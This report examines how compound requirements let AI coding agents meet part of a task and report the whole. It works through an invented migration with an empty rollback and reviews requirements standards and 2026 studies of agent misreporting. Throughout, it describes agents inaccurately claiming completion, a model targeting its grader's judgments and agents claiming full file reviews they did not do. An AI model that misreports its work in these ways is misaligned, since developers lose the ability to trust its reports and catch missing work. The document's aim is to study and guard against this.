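# Atomic, independently verifiable requirements as a guard against partial completion by AI agents

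## Compound requirements and how part of one passes for the whole

In engineering, a requirement is a written statement of something that a finished piece of work must do or be. Requirements engineers have long advised putting one condition in each requirement and wording it so that somebody can check it. *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), calls a requirement with one condition "singular". When a requirement contains several conditions, an AI agent can meet the easy ones, leave the others, and report the whole requirement as done. People who give work to agents need to know how far the old advice protects against this.

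### The agent, its report and the verifier

Here, an agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model calls a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, receives the result and chooses the next step, until it stops and writes a final message. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's task, transcript and outcome. The task is the work to do, with its inputs and success criteria. The transcript is the complete record of one attempt, including tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards. In the guide's example, an agent that books flights may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

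People mostly read the agent's last message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a report as the agent's complete account of its work at a particular point in a conversation, and a claim as a checkable statement within it. According to the paper, reports matter because developers rarely follow each action. They hand over a task, come back later, and use the report to decide what to accept and what to investigate. When a job runs over several sessions, the agent that resumes it starts with a fresh context and depends on records of earlier work, so it can take a false claim in a report as fact.

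The verifier is the program, second language model or person that decides whether the work meets a requirement. It judges the work against clauses, which are the separately stated conditions in the written requirements. A clause is compound if it can be split into two or more conditions that the work can meet or break independently, and atomic if it can't.

### A migration with no way back

A software team might give a coding agent this task: "Move all customer records to the new schema, and make the migration safely reversible." A schema is the layout of a database's tables and columns. A migration is a script that changes the layout and carries the existing data across. The second half of the task is to provide a rollback, a way to return to the old layout with the data intact if something goes wrong.

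Suppose that the old table keeps each customer's name and address in one row, and that the new schema puts addresses in a table of their own. The agent might go about it like this:

1. It writes the forward step of the migration, which creates the new tables, copies the rows into them and deletes the old table.
2. It adds a reverse step, because the migration tool wants one, and leaves it empty.
3. It runs the forward step on a test database, then runs a test that counts the customers before and after and compares a sample of the addresses. The test passes.
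4. It reports that all customer records are on the new schema, that the tests pass, and that the migration is safely reversible.

Most of this work is sound. The agent copied the records and the test passed. But nobody can restore the old layout, because the old table is gone and the reverse step does nothing.

Established tools allow a reverse step that does nothing. In Django, a framework for building websites, an operation that runs database commands counts as irreversible if it has no reverse commands. Django's *Migration Operations* offers a do-nothing placeholder, `noop`, to make the operation reversible. GitLab's *Migration Style Guide*, the rules for changes to the company's own databases, requires every migration to be reversible but acknowledges that some are not, because they destroy information about the earlier state. Those migrations must still include an empty `down` step,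 with a comment explaining why the data cannot be restored. GitLab has fair reasons for this convention, since it uses the `down` step mainly in development and fixes problems in production by rolling forward. But "reversible" can then mean either that the reverse command runs without an error or that it restores the data. An agent that has ensured only the first can report a migration as "reversible" and be correct by the tool's definition.

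The strong meaning requires much more work, and the rollback could easily take more than the original migration. Google Cloud's guide to migrating between database systems treats the rollback as a full migration that needs its own testing. Clients keep writing to the new database after the switch, so those changes must be copied back too, and the rollback may be needed days or weeks later. If the original migration joined or aggregated data, reversing it may be impossible unless the new database also keeps the individual values.

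The requirement is A and B, where A is "all customer records are on the new schema" and B is "the migration is safely reversible". The work meets the requirement only if both hold. The test in step 3 checks only A, so even a good test of A would pass when A holds and B doesn't, which would leave the team with no rollback. The agent nevertheless reports that both hold. A reader who sees "tests pass" next to that claim will tend to take it as evidence for both, although the result would have been the same whatever the reverse step contained. The test can also pass when A is false, because a copy that drops one customer and duplicates another leaves the count unchanged, and a sample of addresses may miss both errors.

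Partial satisfaction means meeting some of a requirement's conditions but not others. Whether the agent has also overclaimed depends on what it wrote about the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in a final response, an action or level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. This definition depends on neither the agent's intent nor whether the work succeeded. An agent that does half the job and reports doing half has not overclaimed. The agent in the example has overclaimed, at least under the strong meaning of "reversible", because its own transcript contains the empty reverse step. If it had written a plausible reverse step but never run it, the transcript would not support its claim but would not contradict it either. Yang and colleagues also count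 such unsupported claims as unfaithful reporting, so their category is broader.

### Where the extra conditions hide

The word "and" gives the migration sentence away, but a clause can be compound without it. Four forms come up again and again.

| Form | Example | How part can pass for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction ("A and B") | "Add a login page and record failed attempts." | The page works and no record exists. |
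| Quantifier | "Check every file in the folder for passwords." | The agent opens 40 files out of 41. |
| Condition | "Create the table, also when the table already exists." | The script works on an empty database and crashes on a live one. |
| Quality word | "Delete the old accounts safely." | Nobody has settled what "safely" covers. |

Compound requirements joined by a conjunction are the easiest to find, since a search for joining words turns up most of them. INCOSE tells authors to avoid "and", "or", "unless", "as well as" and other joining words for this reason.

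A requirement that uses a quantifier such as "every" combines multiple conditions without stating how many. For a folder of 41 files, "review every file" sets 41 conditions, and the agent fails the requirement if it leaves one file unread. The verifier needs to know which files are in the folder, because an agent could report "I reviewed the files" after opening 40 or all 41. INCOSE recommends "each" in place of "all", "any" or "both". This doesn't reduce the number of conditions, but it makes it a little easier to remember that there are several items to check.

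A conditional requirement divides the circumstances into cases and calls for the right behaviour in all of them. A test on a fresh database exercises only the case where the table is absent. Authors often leave the cases unstated, and INCOSE asks them to spell out when a condition applies so that readers need not infer it from context. In the migration sentence, the unstated condition is when the rollback happens. A script that rolls back correctly five minutes after the move may lose a week of sign-ups if it is run a week later, when the new tables contain new customers.

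Quality words cause a different problem. "Safely" could mean that no record disappears, that the website stays up during the rollback, that someone takes a backup first, or several of these together. Two engineers could watch the same rollback, agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it was safe, because they define the word differently. More evidence wouldn't settle the disagreement, so someone has to decide what "safely" covers before anyone can split the clause or check it. INCOSE's list of vague adjectives to avoid includes "adequate", "sufficient" and "reasonable", and "safe" would fit on it too. A useful rule of thumb from Anthropic for tasks in general is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same pass or fail verdict.

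The fourteen-word migration sentence therefore contains a conjunction, a quantifier ("all") and a quality word, and it implies a condition about timing. Describing a compound requirement as "A and B" is only a first approximation.

### What "independent" has to mean

The obvious remedy is to split the sentence and have a verifier judge the parts independently. "Independently" can mean several things, and it matters which kind of independence a team has.

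Clauses in a requirement can be separable in the sense that the work could break one while meeting the rest. When customer records must be moved with a working rollback, for example, all the records may arrive with no way to reverse the move, or the rollback may work even though the move missed some customers. Separable clauses can still depend on each other. The rollback can't be tested until the migration has run, but one clause can then pass while the other fails.

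It can also mean that the clause has its own evidence, an observation that would probably have been different if the clause were unmet. For the rollback, that might mean running the forward step, then the reverse step, and comparing the result with a copy made beforehand. The customer count from step 3 does not qualify. GitLab has a similar requirement that each migration include a comment describing how the author tested its reversibility.

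The comment is still the author's own account, though. Independent verification can also mean that someone other than the agent judges the work. In a worked example from Anthropic's developer documentation, one agent drafts a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric vehicles, with verbatim quotations from its sources. A separate grader fetches every page the brief cites, searches it for the quoted words, checks that the quotation supports the claim, and scores the brief's coverage against a seven-item checklist.

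In practice, a requirement can have some of these properties without the others. An agent might split the migration sentence, test each half properly and mark its own work. The clauses are then separable and have their own evidence, but no outsider has judged them. The agent would still catch the missing rollback if it ran its tests honestly. A reviewer from another team might instead take the sentence as a whole, see that the test passed, and approve the work even though the rollback is missing. A clause is independently verifiable, in the sense that matters for partial completion, when a verifier can judge it met or unmet on its own evidence, without relying on the verdict for another clause or on the agent's word.

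### Rubrics, model judges and training on a score

Anthropic sorts verifiers, which it calls graders, into code, models and people, each with different strengths. A program that runs the rollback and compares the tables is fast and cheap and gives reproducible results, but such programs tend to reject valid solutions that take an unexpected form. People set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. A model judge is a language model that evaluates the work, sometimes along with the transcript. It can handle free text and nuance, but it may give different verdicts on the same work, and users need to calibrate it against human graders.

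A model judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for one task, where each criterion is a clause written for a grader. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, has a model mark each criterion pass or fail and uses the fraction passed as the score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the more general form, a weighted sum. Both use additive scoring, in which a met clause can offset an unmet one. The alternative is conjunctive acceptance, in which the work counts only if every clause passes.

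Developers also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's attempts at a task receives a score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the reward can come from running tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extended the method to medicine and science, using checklist-style rubrics to produce the reward. Rubric-based rewards are easy to interpret, but, as *Autorubric* (2026) points out, they lack the deterministic verification of a programmatic check.

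Training reinforces whatever passes verification. If the verifier checks only the copy, an attempt with an empty rollback earns the same reward as one with a working rollback and is much easier to produce.

### Why the rollback goes missing

An agent may leave out the rollback because it cannot write one, as when the forward step destroys information that no reverse step can restore. It may also lose track of the second half of the requirement during a long run. Or training may have taught it to aim at the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that directly targets its grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers intended. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that stop early,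 claim to have finished, and often seem to "try" to make sloppy or incomplete output look good, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The essay reports one author's experience, and the quotation marks around "try" are in the original.

These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, but the team doesn't need to know the cause to decide whether to accept the work. A test that runs the reverse step and compares the result with the original table will fail if the reverse step is empty, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for what the team does next. An agent that forgot the rollback can probably add it when told. If the rollback was impossible, the team has to change the requirement, or change the forward step so that it keeps the old data. A reward-seeking agent is harder to handle because it may also try to pass the new test without meeting the requirement, in which case the separate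 clause protects the team only as well as its test does.

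## What requirements standards ask of a single requirement

A separate clause for the rollback helps only if it is well written, and engineers have standards for writing requirements. The main international one is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which engineers usually call 29148. It applies to systems, software and services of any size, and it treats the qualities of a single requirement separately from those of a set. ISO sells the full text, but INCOSE covers the same ground in a free summary of its guide, and the wording that follows is INCOSE's.

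### Nine characteristics

INCOSE wants each requirement to be necessary, appropriate (pitched at the right level of detail), unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct and conforming (in line with an agreed pattern). Partial completion turns mainly on these:

- A singular requirement states "a single capability, characteristic, constraint, or quality factor".
- An unambiguous requirement has a clear intent and "can be interpreted in only one way by all intended audiences".
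- A verifiable requirement has a structure and wording that let somebody verify the result "to the approving authority's satisfaction".

The migration sentence fails on all three counts, because of its "and" and its "safely".

The definition of "verifiable" makes verification depend on whoever approves the work and doesn't restrict where the evidence comes from. Read literally, it means a team lead who is satisfied with the agent's final message has verified the rollback. The migration example requires independent verifiability, which is stricter.

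### A flawed requirement is still a requirement

Computer scientist Bertrand Meyer objects to writing such qualities into the definition of a requirement. In *Effective Technical Definitions*, on BLOG@CACM, he criticizes IEEE standard 1220 of 1998, which defines a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous, "testable or measurable", and necessary for the product to be acceptable. Meyer argues that a definition should describe a thing and leave rules about it to another place. A definition of speed, for instance, gives the ratio of distance to time and doesn't include speed limits. Under the IEEE definition, an ambiguous requirement would not be a requirement at all, which he calls nonsense because nearly every requirements document contains some ambiguity. He also finds the choice of qualities arbitrary, and his own handbook on requirements discusses fourteen.

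This criticism hardly applies to singularity. The 1998 definition doesn't mention it, and INCOSE lists it separately from the definition, which is where Meyer wants such prescriptions. The definition in 29148 even comes with a note that a requirement expresses "one or more particular needs", though the same note includes the word "unambiguous", which Meyer could fairly criticize. If anything, his argument supports the team with the missing rollback, because their sentence was still a requirement, though a poor one, and it covered both halves.

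Meyer also objects to the "or" in the 1998 definition's phrase "testable or measurable". He asks whether it gives the reader a choice, and guesses that the committee meant "and".

### One thought per sentence

Two of INCOSE's forty-two rules deal with this directly. Rule 18 is to write a single sentence containing a single thought. Rule 19 is to avoid joining words such as "and", "or", "unless", "then", "but", "whether" and "otherwise".

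The joining words cause different problems. "And" combines two obligations that then get a single verdict. "Or" can leave it unclear whether doing either one is enough, as in Meyer's example. "Unless" introduces an exception that needs its own test. For example, if the requirement is "Delete the account unless the customer has an open order," a script that never deletes anything would pass a test that used only customers with open orders.

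Other rules in the same group catch compound requirements that contain no joining word. Authors should keep subordinate text out of parentheses and list the members of a set instead of naming the set with a group noun. Under the second rule, "customer records" would become a list of the tables the team means. The list matters if, say, the company keeps customers' marketing preferences in a separate table that nobody mentioned to the agent.

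INCOSE allows some logic within a single requirement. Rule 15 calls for a fixed notation, such as "[X AND Y]", where a requirement needs a logical expression, and Rule 18 allows relevant sub-clauses to condition and qualify the single thought. So a requirement such as "Create the table, also when the table already exists" can be singular by INCOSE's rules but not atomic, because it can still be partially satisfied.

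### Four ways to verify

Systems engineers usually recognise four methods of verification. Inspection means examining the system without running it. Analysis means using calculations, models or other data to work out whether the system meets the requirement, often because a direct trial would be impractical. Demonstration means operating the system and watching whether it does what it should, with little or no measurement. Testing means operating it under controlled conditions and comparing measurements with expected values.

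Whether anyone notices the problem with the rollback depends on the verification method. A reviewer who inspects the migration file will see that the reverse step is empty, but might well miss a mistake in one that looks plausible. A demonstration could more easily miss the problem, because the reverse command finishes without an error even when the step is empty. A test that compares the restored tables with a copy would catch both the empty step and the faulty one. Analysis is used for a different kind of question, such as how long a rollback would take on ten million rows if it took a minute on ten thousand.

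A requirement that doesn't specify how it will be verified leaves some of its meaning undefined. The ISO/IEC/IEEE outlines for system and software specifications both include a separate heading for verification.

### The migration in three clauses

In the vocabulary of 29148, the original sentence is a "parent" requirement and the requirements that somebody derives from it are its "children". It could have these three:

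| Clause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The new tables match the schema. | After the forward step, a program reads the table definitions from the database and compares them with the schema file. |
| Every old record appears once in the new tables, with its values unchanged. | A program matches a copy of the old table, made beforehand, to the new tables by customer number and compares every value. |
| Running the rollback restores the original tables exactly. | On a test database that contains real-looking records, a program runs the forward step, then the reverse step, and compares the definitions and rows with the earlier copy. |

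The agent's work in the example may pass the first two checks, but it fails the third. The agent tested its work by counting customers and sampling addresses, which is too weak a test for the second clause and irrelevant to the others.

Each clause can fail while the others hold. The tables can have the right layout but be missing half the customers, or the records can arrive intact in tables that lack a column the schema requires. A forward step that loses a customer might still have a perfect rollback if the reverse step works from a saved copy of the old table. Checking the third clause requires running the forward step, but the result doesn't depend on whether the second clause passes.

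"Safely reversible" has become "restores the original tables exactly", which a program can check by comparing two states of the database. The new wording covers only one possible meaning of "safely", and any other meaning the team wants needs its own clause. The word "exactly" may also have a result the team won't like, since an exact restoration a week after the move would delete that week's sign-ups. The third clause suits a rollback that happens before anyone writes to the new tables, and a later rollback needs a different clause. Splitting the sentence makes this gap easier to see, but somebody still has to decide what the team wants.

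INCOSE would also question "every", which is on its list of absolutes to avoid because they are often unachievable. Here it is achievable, because the old table holds a finite number of records and a program can compare them all. INCOSE's preferred word, "each", would work just as well.

The second clause isn't strictly atomic. A record could appear once with a wrong address or twice with the right one, and either error could occur for any customer in a table of 5,000. Splitting the clause into thousands would gain nothing, because the comparison already covers every value in every record and fails if one is wrong. It is sensible to stop splitting once a single check covers everything in the clause. Designers of grading rubrics have their own atomicity rules, and a benchmark called SpecGuardBench has an operational test of atomicity.

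### Independent in what sense?

Many software teams write user stories instead of formal requirements. A user story is a short description of something a user wants, and the team fills in the details in conversation. In 2003 the software developer Bill Wake proposed the acronym INVEST as a checklist for good stories, which should be independent, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable.

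Wake's "independent" is a planning criterion, which is not what the migration team needs. Independent stories overlap as little as possible, so a team can schedule and build them in any order. The rollback clause fails this criterion because nobody can finish a reverse step before the forward step exists, yet it has its own evidence. Stories can also meet the criterion without having separate evidence. A team could build "export customers as a spreadsheet" and "export customers as a PDF" in either order, and then check both with one test that opens the export menu.

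"Testable" is more relevant. Somebody who can't think of a test for a story, such as one that requires something to be "safely reversible", probably doesn't know yet what they want. "Small" helps too, although Wake meant a small amount of work, and a story that takes an afternoon can still contain two conditions. "Valuable" conflicts with fine splitting. Customers get nothing from tables that match a schema, so the first migration clause would make a poor user story even though it makes a good check.

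### Rules for people, applied to agents

These lists all assume that people will read and carry out the requirements. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines requirements engineering as a function that mediates between an acquirer and a supplier, and INCOSE calls a requirement an "agreed-to obligation". If a supplier delivers half of a compound requirement, the two sides can argue about whether it has met its obligation. Separate requirements leave less to argue about. Separate requirements also make records easier to keep. A traceability matrix links each requirement to the need behind it and to the part of the system that implements it, and a test plan gives each requirement a method and a result, so a compound requirement puts two answers into one cell.

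The record-keeping reasons apply to agents almost unchanged. A team that receives a finished migration wants to know which condition each piece of evidence supports, and a table with one condition per row shows this whether a contractor or a model did the work.

The contractual reason applies less well to AI agents. An agent signs nothing and pays no penalty, so a list of clauses constrains it only if a verifier checks the work against them. A human contractor has a financial reason to ask what "safely" means before starting, because a dispute at the end would be expensive. An agent may choose an interpretation without asking, so unambiguous wording is probably more important for agents than for contractors.

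*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) repeats older estimates that correcting a requirements error costs about 8 times as much in design as in the requirements phase, 100 times as much in integration and testing, and more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in operation. Those multipliers come from large engineering programmes and are a poor guide to a coding task that an agent can redo in an hour. Correcting a migration that has deleted the only copy of the old table is closer to the high end of that range.

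### Language models as reviewers of requirements

If people tend to write compound requirements, a language model could perhaps find them before an agent starts work. 29148 calls this kind of review "requirements verification", which means checking whether the requirements are well formed, not checking the finished product.

Shefa and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI on thirteen requirements from a NASA design competition for a small robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three reviewers, two of them with decades of experience, judged each requirement separately against INCOSE's characteristics and then agreed on an answer key. Each model reviewed the set 100 times. Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers chose for the closest study, found a median of 33% of the defects and raised false alarms on 11% of the sound judgments. Its results varied a good deal, and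 even its best run found only half of the defects. GPT-5 found more, with a median of 47%, but its false-alarm rate was 24%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 47% to an Anthropic model, which doesn't match its results section.)

All ten models had a higher median detection rate on a second set of requirements. Students had written the twenty requirements in this set in twenty minutes, for a device that fetches books for wheelchair users. The researchers suggest that models do better when the defects are obvious.

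Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) followed up in *MARQ* by giving three models the same thirteen NASA requirements, with and without a checklist of expert rules for applying each characteristic. The table gives medians over 100 runs for both studies.

| Model | Expert rules | Defects missed | False alarms | Singularity defects missed | Singularity false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 67% | 11% | 50% | 18% |
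| Claude Opus 5 | No | 37% | 26% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 17% | 11% | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 35% | 34% | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 10% | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 83% | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 43% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

The expert rules reduced the overall share of missed defects for every model, but they didn't help with singularity. Claude Opus 5 usually found all the singularity defects without the rules, but missed half of them in every run with the rules. This is a little surprising because the experts who produced the answer key also supplied the reasoning behind the rules, so models given the rules should have had an advantage.

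However, the rates imply that only two of the thirteen requirements had a singularity defect, so "50%" means that the model missed one of them. This suggests that a model can overlook a compound requirement even when the prompt defines singularity and asks about it. Two cases are too few to conclude that expert rules make a model worse at spotting such requirements.

Shefa and colleagues suggest that simpler rule-based methods may suit singularity better, since its violations are largely structural. One such method, a search for joining words, would flag the "and" in the migration sentence every time, but it would also flag harmless phrases such as "terms and conditions" and would miss "safely".

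Neither study measured verifiability. The researchers left it out, along with feasibility, because the material didn't describe the organisation's capabilities well enough to judge either. That is reasonable for space station hardware, where a check may need facilities the organisation lacks. Verifiability is easier to judge for a database migration, because the team knows whether it can run a rollback on a copy. But the studies don't show whether a model can recognise a clause that nobody could check, which matters at least as much for partial completion as spotting two requirements joined by "and".

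### What gets lost in splitting

A model can also do the splitting. In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) had three models split seven old software specifications, about 31,000 words in all, into "atoms". An atom is a minimal statement that the source supports and that a reader can understand on its own. A second model reviewed the atoms and sent back those that needed work.

Ayon and colleagues give the example of a product that uses Qt, a library for building graphical interfaces, and has to run on all the operating systems that Qt supports. Splitting this requirement produced one atom for the library and one for the operating systems, which helps anyone planning tests. The second atom still begins with "It", so a reader who sees it alone has to guess the subject. It also contains "all", so a product that runs on Windows but crashes on Linux would meet only part of it.

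Between 76% and 100% of the atoms passed the review for atomicity, depending on the document and the model. However, Ayon and colleagues found that the reviewing model accepted 33% of the atoms that human annotators considered bad. Bundled claims were the most common reason for revision, at 30.4%, so even a model instructed to separate independent statements often left them together at first.

The atoms were mostly faithful to the source, with median scores typically between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1 on an automatic measure of whether a text supports a statement. Coverage, the share of the source that had a close match among the atoms, varied far more, from 93.5% in the best case to 35.6% in the worst. Some of this loss was deliberate, because the review step removed redundant and vague text, and coverage is only an estimate based on similar wording. Still, a model can write a list of accurate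 clauses and leave out a condition that the original contained.

That would be a serious failure in an agent's task, because if the splitter drops the rollback, the agent can pass every check on the list and still leave the task incomplete. Removing vague text is risky for the same reason. "Safely" is vague, but it was the only hint that the team cared about more than a reverse command that runs. The parent and child links in 29148 suggest going through the parent requirement and finding the child that covers each part of it. This is slow for a specification of several thousand words, but it takes a minute for the fourteen-word migration sentence, where "safely" needs the most attention.

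## Coding agents that did part of the work and reported all of it

The migration with the empty rollback is an invented example, but two studies from 2026 found real agents doing much the same thing. Yang and colleagues examined conversations between developers and coding agents, where the requirements were whatever the developers typed. These conversations show what agents leave out of ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, in which the agent always has to review a collection of files, so a program can count how many it opened. The benchmark gives a rate, but only for this one kind of task.

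### Finding false reports in real conversations

The conversations come from SWE-chat, a dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had switched on a tool that records what their agents do (*SWE-chat*, 2026). These developers are early adopters and may not be typical of people who use coding agents.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search SWE-chat and a second collection for episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. They found 16,118 episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported the state of its work. This share grew over time, while the overall rate of such episodes fell.

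Yang and colleagues checked 1,221 of these misreports against the original conversations. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim in the agent's report and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims from 297 cases. They compared each claim with the record of the agent's work and noted whether the record contradicted the claim or merely failed to support it. Two of the researchers independently sorted the claims into types. Their agreement averaged 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could not settle 56 claims because the records didn't show what state the work had been in, so the analysis covers 339 claims from 258 cases.

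| Type of false or unsupported claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated completeness | 110 (32.4%) | The agent reported a change as complete when part of the page still had the old controls. |
| Overstated handling of conditions | 71 (20.9%) | The agent raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000, but the page went on asking for 100. |
| Intermediate result taken as proof | 56 (16.5%) | A plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real service, then hung when the user tried it. |
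| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent counted 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without ruling out the others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check was of the previous version. |

A few claims belong to more than one type. Yang and colleagues group the top three rows under "overstated task success," which covers 235 claims (69.3%).

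A little over half of the claims overstate either completeness or the handling of conditions. Both kinds report a partly satisfied requirement as fully satisfied, and they correspond roughly to the quantifiers and conditions that can go unnoticed in a requirement. The 56 intermediate results are a problem of evidence, because the agent had checked one thing and reported another, like the agent that counted customers and then reported that the migration was reversible.

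In many of these cases the agent had edited the right kind of file, the tests had passed and the push had succeeded, so a reviewer looking for signs of effort would have found them.

### Three jobs reported as finished

In one case, an agent had to update a pull request (a proposal to merge one branch of code into another) that tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, their own copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. The user noticed because its page still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, which also changed nothing, before it found that it had the wrong repository. It then pushed to the fork and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the merge.

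Another developer wanted a web page to offer domains in a dropdown. The agent changed the `IpMappingForm` form and the server code behind it, built the project without errors and reported "All changes are in place." The page's separate inline controls for adding and editing entries still had text boxes.

The third case was a database migration. The task required the same indexes (structures that let the database find rows quickly) on tables that the migration created, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." However, for any table whose primary or foreign key was already composite (made up of several columns), the code returned before the step that ensured the indexes. A table with a composite key and no indexes would therefore still have had none after the migration, and the tests did not cover that case.

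A separate clause could have exposed each gap:

| Job | Separate clause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | The latest commit on the pull request is the merge that passed the tests. | A program asks the hosting service for the pull request's latest commit and compares its identifier with that of the tested merge. |
| Dropdown | Each control on the page that takes a domain is a dropdown. | A browser script opens the page, including the inline controls, and lists every field that takes a domain. |
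| Indexes | A table that has a composite key but lacks its indexes has them after the migration. | A program creates such a table, runs the migration and compares the indexes with those of a newly created table. |

These clauses are this report's inferences from the case descriptions. Yang and colleagues did not propose or test them, and such clauses are much easier to write after learning what went wrong.

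The pull request clause is the easiest to imagine somebody writing in advance, since it only restates what the user wanted and where to look for it. The dropdown clause would have been harder to write. "Each control" helps only if the verifier starts from the page rather than the form, and a developer who had forgotten about the inline controls might well have written "the form has a dropdown", a requirement the agent's work would have met.

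The index clause is harder still, because splitting it would not have been enough. A careful split would probably have produced three clauses, for tables that the migration creates, rebuilds and recovers, and all three could have passed on tables with ordinary keys. The agent's code introduced the exception for composite keys, and nothing in the wording of the requirement pointed to it. A reviewer who read the code might have found it, or a tester who routinely starts migrations from odd states.

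Many of the reports would also have been better if the agent had attached evidence to each claim. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming completion state which version of the work it means, the conditions under which it checked the work, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unchecked. The agent would then have reported that the plugin started with a stand-in service and that nobody had yet tried it with the real one.

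Sorting out a false claim took a mean of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. These figures are fairly modest, but they cover only errors that users noticed and exclude the time users spent noticing them.

### Why the admitted errors give no rate

Yang and colleagues selected only false or unsupported claims for their sample of 339, so the 69.3% is not the share of all reports that overstate success.

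The selection also affects which errors appear, because a claim entered the sample only if a user noticed the problem, objected, and got an admission. The user with the pull request could see that the page still showed conflicts. A missing index gives no such sign until somebody complains that the database is slow, and an empty rollback gives none until somebody needs it. The sample therefore probably underrepresents the quiet omissions that a team should worry about most, although nobody can tell from these data how many are missing.

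To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could, yielding 435 usable reports. One researcher checked the claims against the records, and another verified the results. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

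This figure covers every type of unfaithful claim, including a wrong count of to-do items, so the share of reports that overstated completion is probably lower. However, the researchers did not count claims they couldn't settle as unfaithful, which may push the figure down. Yang and colleagues present it as a description of these 435 reports, not an estimate for the whole dataset. Even so, a developer in a similar position would be unwise to accept a report without checking it.

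They also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It receives the agent's report and the record of the work, and is guided by the types of error found earlier. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
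| One general question | 60% | 79% |

This fits the idea that a verifier does better with specific questions than with a general one, but the evidence is only suggestive. The two procedures also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error types.

A checker of this sort starts from the agent's claims, so it can miss a requirement that the agent skipped and never mentioned. If the agent in the migration example had not mentioned the rollback, there would have been no claim about it to check. A list of clauses taken from the requirement would still have included the rollback.

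### When the requirement is to review every file

OverclaimBench removes most of the uncertainty about what the agent did. Smyth and colleagues wrote five scenarios in which an agent has to review a collection of files and write a short brief. They planted defects in each collection and recorded which lines an agent would have to read to find them.

| Scenario | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
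| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Check of a set of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

They tested twelve models, running eight proprietary ones in their makers' command-line tools and four open-weight ones in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. The largest collection filled 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so those agents had room to read everything. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews and did not pressure them to exaggerate.

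The measure of coverage is lenient. A file counts as "touched" if the agent's tool output included at least one line found in no other file. Reading the first line is enough, but seeing the file's name in a listing isn't. Smyth and colleagues chose this threshold because an agent may reasonably use targeted searches instead of reading every file in full.

Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, touched every file in 47 of its 100 runs. A second language model then compared the agents' final messages and saved reports with the coverage data. In 409 of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 it didn't disclose the gap, and in the other 152 it admitted that its review was partial. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, or 80.4% of the incomplete runs. When they repeated the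 judging eight times on the same material, the verdicts were unanimous for 91% of the runs.

Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service and added that this was "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unopened.

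Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a partial review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that there was more to look for.

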